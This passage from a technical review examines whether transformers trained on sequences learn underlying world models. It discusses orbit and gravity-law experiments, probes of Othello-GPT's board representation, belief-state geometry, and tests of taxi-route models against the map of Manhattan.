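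3. They fine-tune a copy of the transformer to predict these labels from the planet's positions.
4. They repeat this with fresh orbits and weights until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. They give all the copies the same held-out orbits and compare the predictions for pairs of moments.

The comparison for moments i and j uses the average squared difference

d(i, j) = mean over D of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²,

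where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D. Two moments with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities get nearly the same label under any of the weighted sums. A learner that extrapolates from the state should therefore give them similar predictions in all 100 copies. Moments in very different states should usually get different predictions.

Because many functions fit 100 examples, the researchers compare the copies with an oracle instead of scoring their accuracy. The oracle is a simple model that learns from the same labels but receives the six numbers directly. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, pairs of moments that are far apart in the oracle's predictions would be equally far apart in the transformer's, but they weren't. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were very similar.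 The paper reports comparable failures in the board game Othello and in a simple walk along a line.

### Five laws of gravity

A weighted sum of masses and velocities is an artificial quantity that astronomers don't need, so the researchers also tested the force on the planet, which is central to Newton's theory.

The researchers first fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on each orbit and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although the task should be easy. The researchers had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. Most of the planets also move in near-circles, so the force on them hardly changes in strength. The Sun's pull on Earth varies by about 7 percent over a year. Only the pull on Mercury, whose orbit is more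 elongated, varies greatly, by a factor of 2.3. An arrow of length 1 from the planet to the Sun would be nearly right in most cases, so a model that can't produce one is missing something more basic than the inverse-square law.

The larger test used 10,000 simulated systems, 9,000 of them for fine-tuning and 1,000 for testing. This time the transformer had to predict the strength of the force without any scaling, so that the star's mass would matter. To make the task easier, the researchers added two labelled moments from every test orbit to the training data. They also tested the model only on states close to those in training. Then they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to the model's predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. On five samples of test points,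 which the paper calls galaxies, the search returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

- [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
- cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. If the masses are in solar units, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet at every distance, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

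The oracle for this test received the true masses, distances and velocities, and predicted each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the data were enough for a learner that had the right variables.

The oracle's success also shows a limit of the method. The oracle is a simple pattern learner that averages the two nearest examples and contains no law of gravitation. The search still found Newton's law in its output because the output was accurate. So the transformer's failure shows that its predicted forces were wrong, but a success would not have shown that it used a law to calculate them.

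Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. All five samples are random selections from the same test set, and the predictions all come from the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. When no short formula fits that function well, a search for one can easily return a different bad formula for each sample. The safer conclusion is that nothing close to Newton's law describes the model's predictions.

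### Masses that leave no trace

The comparison with the oracle has a more serious flaw. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, m₁, which the oracle received directly, but the positions carry almost no information about it. In Newton's theory a planet's path around a much heavier star doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another.

The two labelled moments from each test orbit partly make up for this. Within one orbit only the distance changes, so a single known force determines all the others. If the force is 8 units at 2 AU, it must be 2 units at 4 AU. But to use this, the fine-tuned transformer has to store a constant for each of 1,000 test orbits and retrieve it when the orbit comes up again, so the task tests memory as well as physics. A model that had learned the law and lacked only m₁ would still produce forces proportional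 to m₂/r², but none of the five formulas has this form.

Vafa's team also ran a variant that mostly removes this problem. They trained a new transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with each body between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the Sun's mass, and measured positions from the pair's centre of mass. Both bodies now move visibly, and a learner could work out their masses from the two paths, because the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the sum. The team also made the inductive bias probe easier by labelling two moments on each orbit and asking the model to predict the labels for the rest of that orbit, where the masses stay constant.

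Symbolic regression on the predicted forces still gave a poor result, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which weakens with distance but at the wrong rate. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force by a factor of 4, but this formula reduces it by a factor of 2.7 between 1 and 2 AU and by a factor of about 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU.

In both versions, the transformer was fine-tuned to minimise squared error. The strongest forces in such data are at least hundreds of millions of times larger than the weakest, so they get nearly all the weight. The nearest-neighbour oracle isn't trained this way and avoids the problem. The force tests are therefore harder for the transformer than they first appear, but this doesn't explain its failure on the solar system, where the forces were scaled.

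### A poor map of space

Two replies appeared in February 2026. *From Kepler to Newton*, by a group at Stanford, accepts that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law and attributes the failure to how the coordinates were fed into the model.

The transformer represents each of the 7,000 coordinate bins by a list of 768 numbers, which start out random, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The Stanford group took the trained model that Vafa's team had released and searched these lists for the direction that best matched the true coordinate. The match had an R² of only about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit plotted with the coordinates recovered this way appears as four fuzzy clouds.

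This helps explain the failure on the solar system, since a model with an imprecise map of space would have trouble producing an arrow that points at the Sun. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same model predicts the next position almost perfectly, so accurate positions must be available somewhere in its computation. The 0.86 measures only what can be read linearly from the lists at the model's input, and the paper acknowledges that the map might exist in a nonlinear form.

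To find out when a good map develops, the group trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce a map of the same quality. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens, and longer lists of numbers for each token did not help. Using fewer bins helped a great deal, but it makes the positions less precise. If 128 bins covered 100 AU, each would be 0.78 AU wide, wider than the gap between the orbits of Venus and Earth.

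The other remedy is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well. The Stanford group traced this to accumulating errors. When a model feeds its own predictions back as input, each small mistake distorts the next prediction, and the simulated planet soon falls into the star or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

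### Long histories give ellipses, short ones give forces

Even with continuous coordinates, Newton's law did not appear. The group trained transformers on single planets whose orbits vary in size, elongation and orientation, then tested which quantities linear probes could read from the activations. When the model could see the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. This included the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points to the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits. The probes recovered the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

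When the group then limited the model to the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Histories of intermediate length gave results in between. The paper calls the model with a long history Keplerian and the one with a short history Newtonian.

The arithmetic of motion shows why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

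r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path towards the star. A model with only two positions needs this last term, which is the force per unit of the planet's mass. Two positions and a known star also determine the whole ellipse, but calculating the ellipse from them is much harder. With 100 positions, a model can fit the ellipse and follow it.

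The formula also implies that a linear probe can recover an approximate force from any model whose activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, however the model made that prediction. This alone may explain the R² of about 0.9 in the Keplerian model.

Two features of the experiment limit its support for the claim that a transformer discovered Newton's law. First, every orbit in these data has the same star, with GM equal to 1, which is why two positions are enough. In the data of Vafa's team the star's mass varies, and a learner needs at least a third position to infer the mass from how strongly the path bends. The transformer given two positions has in effect learned the pull of one star. If that star suddenly lost half its mass, as in the opening example, the planet would escape, but the model would continue to apply the old pull at every step,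 even when given correct positions from after the change. The ellipse model would also fail at first, because most of its history would describe the old orbit.

The other is that training didn't favour calculating the force. The models with long histories made smaller errors over long forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The researchers obtained the Newtonian model by removing information that improved the predictions, and they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two. The assumption that the recent past matters most isn't specific to gravity. But an experimenter who didn't know the law would have to try several history lengths, and choosing the one with the best predictions would produce the Keplerian model.

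*From Kepler to Newton* speculates that the force-based model would generalise better to situations unlike its training data. Fine-tuning both models on forces around unfamiliar stars would test this directly.

### Does the test destroy what it measures?

The other reply defends the original transformer. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the model had learned a good deal about force and that fine-tuning erased it. They trained a 109-million-weight transformer on orbits, as Vafa's team had done, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to the activations in one of its later layers. The probe had to predict the force at the next time step. They tested it on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution and compared it with other ways of getting at the force:

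| Method | Correlation with the true force | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small neural network on the frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The raw coordinates give a much worse result than the activations, so the transformer's layers make the force easier to read. The table doesn't include a transformer with random weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from training.

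Internò's team also found that fine-tuning changed the weights in the later layers by about 10 percent and left the activations there with little resemblance to the originals. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read, while mass stayed as readable as before. On the solar system, the fine-tuned model's force for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the truth, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away. The frozen model did better on most planets but did poorly on Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and on Uranus, where the strength of the force was off by about 70 percent.

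They showed that fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a supernova simulation, their networks predicted the gas poorly, and a linear probe for its internal energy had an error of 140 percent. Fine-tuning a whole network cut the error to 18 percent, so the network had learned the answer during the test. In a simulation of turbulent gas, which the networks predicted better, symbolic regression on the probe's output gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. This is a modest discovery, since pressure was one of the inputs.

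These results are good evidence that a model can fail after fine-tuning and still have the relevant information, but much weaker evidence that the transformer had learned Newton's law.

A mean error of 24.5 percent is large for a law of motion. If Earth felt a pull that was always 24.5 percent too strong, its year would shrink to about 250 days. Yet this kind of transformer predicts positions accurately many steps ahead, so it can't be computing them from the force that the probe recovers. Either it uses a more accurate force that a linear probe can't find, or it predicts positions in some other way, perhaps by following ellipses. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. In the Stanford experiments, a model from which probes could recover the force with an R² of about 0.9 counted as Keplerian. The simulations differ, so the comparison is rough, but the result that one reply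 presents as recovering Newton's law would be a sign in the other that the model hadn't learned it.

The formulas that Internò and colleagues found raise similar doubts. The best has the form 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which they treat as leftover noise. At Jupiter's distance of 5.2 AU, the inverse-square part is about 0.004, so the sine term would have to be very small for the formula to behave like Newton's law. The simplest formula from the same probe is 1/(1/r + 1.16), which grows with distance. It resembles part of the first nonsensical law that Vafa's team reported, with a constant in place of the star's mass.

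Their explanation of the damage applies to fewer cases than the headline result does. They note that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass as the Sun, and argue that such narrow data made the optimiser more likely to discard information that was no longer needed. The star's mass is indeed constant in the solar-system test, where all eight planets share one star. But a constant star mass should make distance more useful, since nothing else then changes the pull on a given planet. The scaling of the forces is a more likely cause, because it made nearly all of them about equally strong, so keeping track of distance would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

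The objection doesn't apply to the 10,000-system test, which produced the five strange laws. The stars in that test had between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the researchers left the forces unscaled. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model there as well, but Internò's team measured the damage on the narrow data. Their main comparison also changes both the method and the training data, since the linear probe learned from 10,000 orbits and the fine-tuned model from planets of a single star.

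Even if fine-tuning did erase the model's information about the force, part of the original conclusion would still hold. Vafa's team wanted to know what a model does with a new task, and one answer is that training on a few forces overwrites information before the model can use it. An astronomer who knew the law of gravitation would not forget it after seeing a few dozen measured forces. So the transformer may well represent something correlated with force and still have no inductive bias towards Newton's law.

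### From readable to used

None of the orbit experiments so far shows that a transformer uses the force to make its predictions. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, went further with a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator. An example is a weight on a spring, whose position x obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0.

Here ẋ is the velocity, ẍ the acceleration, γ the strength of the damping and ω₀ the frequency at which the weight would swing without damping. They trained transformers to predict the next position and velocity from earlier ones, and varied γ and ω₀ between training examples.

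There are several standard ways to do this calculation, and the researchers compared five. One is to infer γ and ω₀ directly. Another is Euler's method, which repeatedly takes the current velocity and acceleration and moves a short step ahead. A third is to use a matrix exponential. If the vector s contains the position and velocity, the equation becomes ṡ = As, where A is a two-by-two table of numbers that depends on γ and ω₀. The exact solution after a time Δt is

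s(t + Δt) = e^(AΔt) s(t), where e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + …

For a given spring and time step, e^(AΔt) is four numbers. Without damping, the new position is x cos θ + v sin θ/ω₀ and the new velocity is v cos θ − ω₀x sin θ, where x and v are the old position and velocity and θ = ω₀Δt.

Each method computes its own intermediate quantities, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for those quantities in the activations. They set four criteria for saying that a model uses a method. A probe must be able to predict the quantity from the activations. Models that encode the quantity more clearly should make better predictions. The quantity should account for most of the variation in the activations, and editing it should change the output in the way the method implies. The matrix exponential did best on all four criteria, and when the researchers edited it in the activations, the predictions shifted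 as the formula implies.

This is stronger evidence than any of the orbit studies provides, because it shows that the quantity affects the output. But it's less clear that the model has found the law of the spring. The matrix e^(AΔt) turns each state into the next, and three successive observations are usually enough to determine its four entries. A model could estimate the matrix by fitting a linear relation to the examples in its input, much as transformers do in the regression experiments of the previous section, without separating the spring's stiffness from its damping. That estimate would hold only for one spring and one time step.

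Gravity is harder to model than a spring for two reasons. The orbit models had to infer the velocities, which the oscillator model was given. Also, one matrix carries an oscillator forward from every position, but no single matrix can capture how the inverse-square force changes with distance. The success with springs therefore doesn't imply that the orbit transformers contain a similar mechanism. To look for one in the same way, an experimenter could edit the force in the Stanford group's two-position model and check whether the planet's path bends by the right amount.

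### A network with the laws of motion built in

Before any of these experiments, researchers had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA data on the motions of 31 bodies in the real solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. They kept the last three years for validation.

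They used a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as a link. A small neural network calculates an interaction for every link. The rest of the calculation is fixed:

- The interaction on one body of a pair is equal and opposite to the interaction on the other, which is Newton's third law.
- The interactions on each body add up to a total.
- The total divided by a learned number gives the body's acceleration, which is Newton's second law, F = ma, with the learned number as the mass.

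The researchers also supplied only relative positions and rotated the data at random, so that the result would not depend on the choice of origin or direction. The network still had to learn the masses and how the interaction depends on them and on distance.

After training, they applied symbolic regression to the interactions that the network had calculated for 500 pairs. The search tried over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

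F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

which is Newton's law with the direction included. The masses that the network had learned were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the small neural network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, because their masses leave little trace in the data.

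The graph network had other advantages over the transformer besides its built-in laws of motion. It trained on accelerations, which Newton's theory links directly to force, while the transformer had only positions. Its training measured errors relative to the size of the acceleration, so weak pulls counted as much as strong ones. The search for a formula could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which ruled out nested sines. The data were also richer, because the Sun pulls on Jupiter, Jupiter pulls on its moons, and one function had to describe both. In the simulated systems of Vafa's main experiment, only the star pulled on anything. Lemos and colleagues say they could rediscover the law only because of the built-in assumptions, but they didn't remove these one at a time, so it is unclear which the transformer most needed.

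The neural network itself did not contain the exact law either. Its squared relative error on accelerations was about 0.2 percent, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 percent, and its predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones within months. The researchers expected it to be accurate only on inputs that resembled its training data. The formula derived from the network predicted orbits better than the network did, and with the refitted masses it did as well as Newton's law with the true masses. Training had produced a good approximation to gravity within the solar system, but a separate search that penalised long formulas was needed to turn this into a law that also applies to galaxies.

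## Do models recover the hidden state behind a sequence of moves?

A law of motion turns one state of a system into the next, so a model that applies the law also needs the state. In the orbit experiments, part of the state was hard to infer because a planet's own mass had almost no effect on its positions. In board games and street maps, the state is a board position or a street corner, which the moves determine exactly and a short program can compute. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on the moves alone and check whether it recovers the state.

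### What an ideal predictor has to track

Imagine a machine that endlessly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who arrives partway through doesn't know the state, so she starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. This list of probabilities is called her belief. After each digit x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

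Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries in the numerator, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

If the observer sees 0, 1, only one place in the cycle fits. The random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she instead sees 1, 0, either digit could have been the random one, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely to come next. But the two beliefs differ about the digit after that. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that merged the two beliefs because they agree about the next digit would lose information it needs one step later.

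*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers keep such beliefs. The theory guarantees this only for an ideal recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token. A transformer can look back at the whole input at every step, so the paper treated the claim that transformers keep these beliefs as a hypothesis.

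Their first process had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens, recorded 64 activations from its last layer for every possible input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal, and they still did when the researchers fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone did not produce the fractal.

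The second process produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions. But this pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. The last layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so a transformer can discard the other distinctions before that layer.

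These processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs to make its predictions. They also connect the theory to board games. When the moves fully determine the position, an ideal observer assigns all probability to that position, so tracking beliefs amounts to tracking the board.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games and found that it predicted legal moves accurately, as if it were tracking the pieces. They did not look for a representation of the board inside the model, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues did in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the simpler game of Othello.

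Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times. The model's input is only a list of squares such as C4, with no information about colours, flips or which squares are neighbours.

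The transformer, known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Li's team trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 tournament games. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the tournament version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the team retrained the model without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent. The test sequences were new to this model, though some of the resulting positions may have appeared in training, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

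Next they trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, while a probe with one hidden layer got 1.7 percent wrong at best. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained transformer, so its accuracy depended on what the trained model had learned.

The activation edits provide stronger evidence. The researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there. They repeated the adjustment in every layer from the fourth on, because otherwise the later layers could draw on unedited information. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edited model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without an edit. On boards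 that no legal game can produce, where memories of past games cannot account for correct moves, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

### Mine and yours

The linear probe failed because it was trained to read each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that accuracy rose from 75 percent to 99.6 percent of squares when linear probes were trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

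Labeling pieces as black or white gives the same information as labeling them as the mover's or the opponent's, once one knows whose turn it is. But the rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores the board from the mover's side can use the same method every turn. To recover black and white from that representation, a probe must reverse its answer after every move, which a linear probe cannot do. A probe can therefore fail because researchers looked for the wrong quantity, which makes its failure weaker evidence that the network lacks a world model.

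The new description also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine". This led to 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method, and removing a disc led to 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear edits and also reports nearly perfect results.

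Adam Karvonen probed chess-playing language models in 2024. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, represents good future moves and depends on those representations in some positions. Leela receives the board as input, though, so this is evidence about planning and not about recovering a hidden state.

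### A thousand patterns

The edits show that the board affects the predicted moves, but not how the model computes the board or gets from it to the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong in summer 2024, looked for the method and found many local rules.

One of them applies when a player has placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 tends to capture the discs beside it, but sometimes B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. Other parts of the network correct the mistake in later layers. The researchers also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game.

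A programmer would identify legal moves with one rule, applied to every square and direction. An empty square is playable if a line of the opponent's discs next to it ends in one of the player's own. Written out case by case, the rule becomes 1,036 patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75 percent of the patterns. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percent on average.

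The report tentatively concludes that the model uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but it doesn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. Several readers replied that a transformer with this architecture may not be able to use a neater method. The obvious method replays up to 60 moves one after another, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't use the finished board from one move in its early layers to compute the next board, because the finished board is available only in the later layers. This is an example of the limit on computation discussed earlier, where rules of thumb may be the best description a network can reach.

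Another reader questioned the contrast. A compiled program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, nobody would recognize them as an algorithm. On this view, the 1,036 patterns count as a rule if a short description generates them all. The programmer's version shows that such a description exists, but the network may have learned each pattern separately. If so, its rare illegal moves should cluster in patterns that were rare in training. The report suggests studying those errors to see whether they come from unusual cases that the heuristics handle badly.

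### Two routes to the same corner

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has recovered the hidden state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

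A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one and impossible after the other, although it may be many moves long. This gives two checks:

- Compression: after two histories that reach the same state, the model should allow the same continuations.
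- Distinction: after two histories that reach different states, the model should allow the continuations that tell them apart, and only after the correct history.

Vafa's team applied both checks to taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The team trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to mimic varying traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

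All three models did very well on the usual measures. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new trips, nearly all their turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97 percent of trips. But on compression, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route model scored only 0.10, the traffic model 0.05, and the random-walk model 0.50, though the random-walk model scored almost perfectly on the distinction check.

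The compression check is strict because the model fails if even one of 30 continuations sampled after one history includes a turn with a probability below 1 percent after the other history. If such disagreements were independent, disagreeing on about 2 percent of continuations would be enough for a score of 0.50. But the researchers report that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in particular places. For the shortest-route model, they found more failures at intersections with more two-way streets.

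A more serious objection is that the checks expect the model to allow every legal turn. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination, and the distinction check would count that as a gap in its map. The random-walk model is the fairest case because its training data include all kinds of turns, and it still failed the compression check half the time.

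### The map and the detours

Vafa's team drew the map implied by each model's routes to show what these failures look like. They asked for directions between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, which were harder trips than the earlier ones, and 20 to 35 percent of the routes were invalid. An algorithm kept the real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route could not continue without it. The resulting maps had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate. The map from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes alone don't explain the models' errors.

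These maps show the models' mistakes and shouldn't be read as pictures stored inside the models. The detours are better evidence of a practical weakness. At random points in a trip, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Doing this at 1 percent of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 percent, and doing it at 10 percent of turns cut the share to 6 percent.

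Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so a detour rate of 1 percent should affect roughly a third of trips. About a third of trips failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes it affected. The random-walk model still completed 93 percent of its trips when half the turns were detours, despite its compression score of 0.50. Its training data included many odd routes, whereas a shortest route never contains a wrong turn.

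The researchers found the same contrast in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and it kept making legal moves after forced detours. The tournament version scored 0.00 on compression and failed after almost any detour. Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data help a model recover structure. But in both domains there was also far more random data, with more than a hundred times as many Othello games. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic model was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better on compression.

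The Othello score also shows that behavioural checks can leave open whether a network has learned the rule or a set of heuristics. A network that seems to contain hundreds of pattern detectors can pass almost perfectly, because heuristics that cover nearly every case make almost the same predictions as the rule.

Vafa's team also used puzzles about three people in three seats to test large language models that had received later training. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21 with up to five further clues per puzzle. If the errors were independent, that score would mean GPT-4 answered about a quarter of the clues inconsistently. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do much better.

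### Boards with the same legal moves

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues asked what models do with a state on a new task. They also applied the paper's inductive bias probe to two systems with a finite number of states. The procedure is the same as for orbits, except that every state gets a random label of 0 or 1. One score measures whether sequences that reach the same state get the same prediction, and the other whether sequences that reach different states get different predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

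The simpler system is a marker that moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Models did well with two positions and worse as the number grew. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for telling apart sequences that end at different positions. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

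In Othello, the paper's own results are hard to reconcile. The researchers compared a transformer that had received next-token training on 20 million games with one that started the new tasks from random weights. They used the two scores above and three ordinary tasks about the board:

| Test | Random starting weights | After next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction | 0.708 | 0.703 |
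| Different boards, different predictions | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The rows after the first two show that training on Othello helped the transformer a great deal. The first two rows alone would suggest that it learned nothing useful about the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* combines those two scores into a ratio and reports that, among five trained architectures, those with a higher ratio do better on the board tasks. Yet the ratio is about 4.5 for the untrained transformer and 1.9 for the trained one, which does far better on those tasks.

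The random labels may explain part of this. A model that stores the board square by square will tend to treat similar boards alike, which helps with counting discs but hurts when similar boards have unrelated labels. An untrained network without this tendency scores higher at telling boards apart. The test boards were also unusually similar, since they came from 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders.

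This doesn't explain the first row, because a model that used only the board would make the same prediction for two move sequences that reach the same board, whatever their labels. The trained transformer must also have used something else, such as the order of the moves. Still, the gains on the other tasks are good evidence that it learned something about the board.

The paper proposes that models group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.625 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 at telling apart different boards with the same legal moves. The four other architectures showed the same gap, as did all five on the line of positions, where the middle positions allow the same moves. Models fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves correct.

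We would expect this grouping from a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the next token. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a model that treats similar boards alike would show a gap too. The paper doesn't report the comparison for untrained networks or for boards matched by the number of shared discs.

The grouping could be compatible with Othello-GPT's nearly perfect board representation if the details are present in the middle layers and fade towards the end. In Li's experiments, the better probe misread 1.7 percent of squares after the seventh layer and 4.6 percent after the eighth. The transformer trained on random bits also lost distinctions in its last layer that weren't needed to predict the next token. Fine-tuning starts from the last layer's output, so the board information initially available for a new task may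 be less detailed than what a probe can find in earlier layers.

### When is a represented state in use?

A probe could find the current intersection in taxi models that usually failed after a single detour, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the state it encodes. Showing that takes, at minimum, an activation edit that changes the output as the new state requires, while other edits of similar size don't have that effect. Othello-GPT meets most of this standard. It made correct moves even when the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, so it's very unlikely that the edits merely disrupted the model and happened to produce the right moves.

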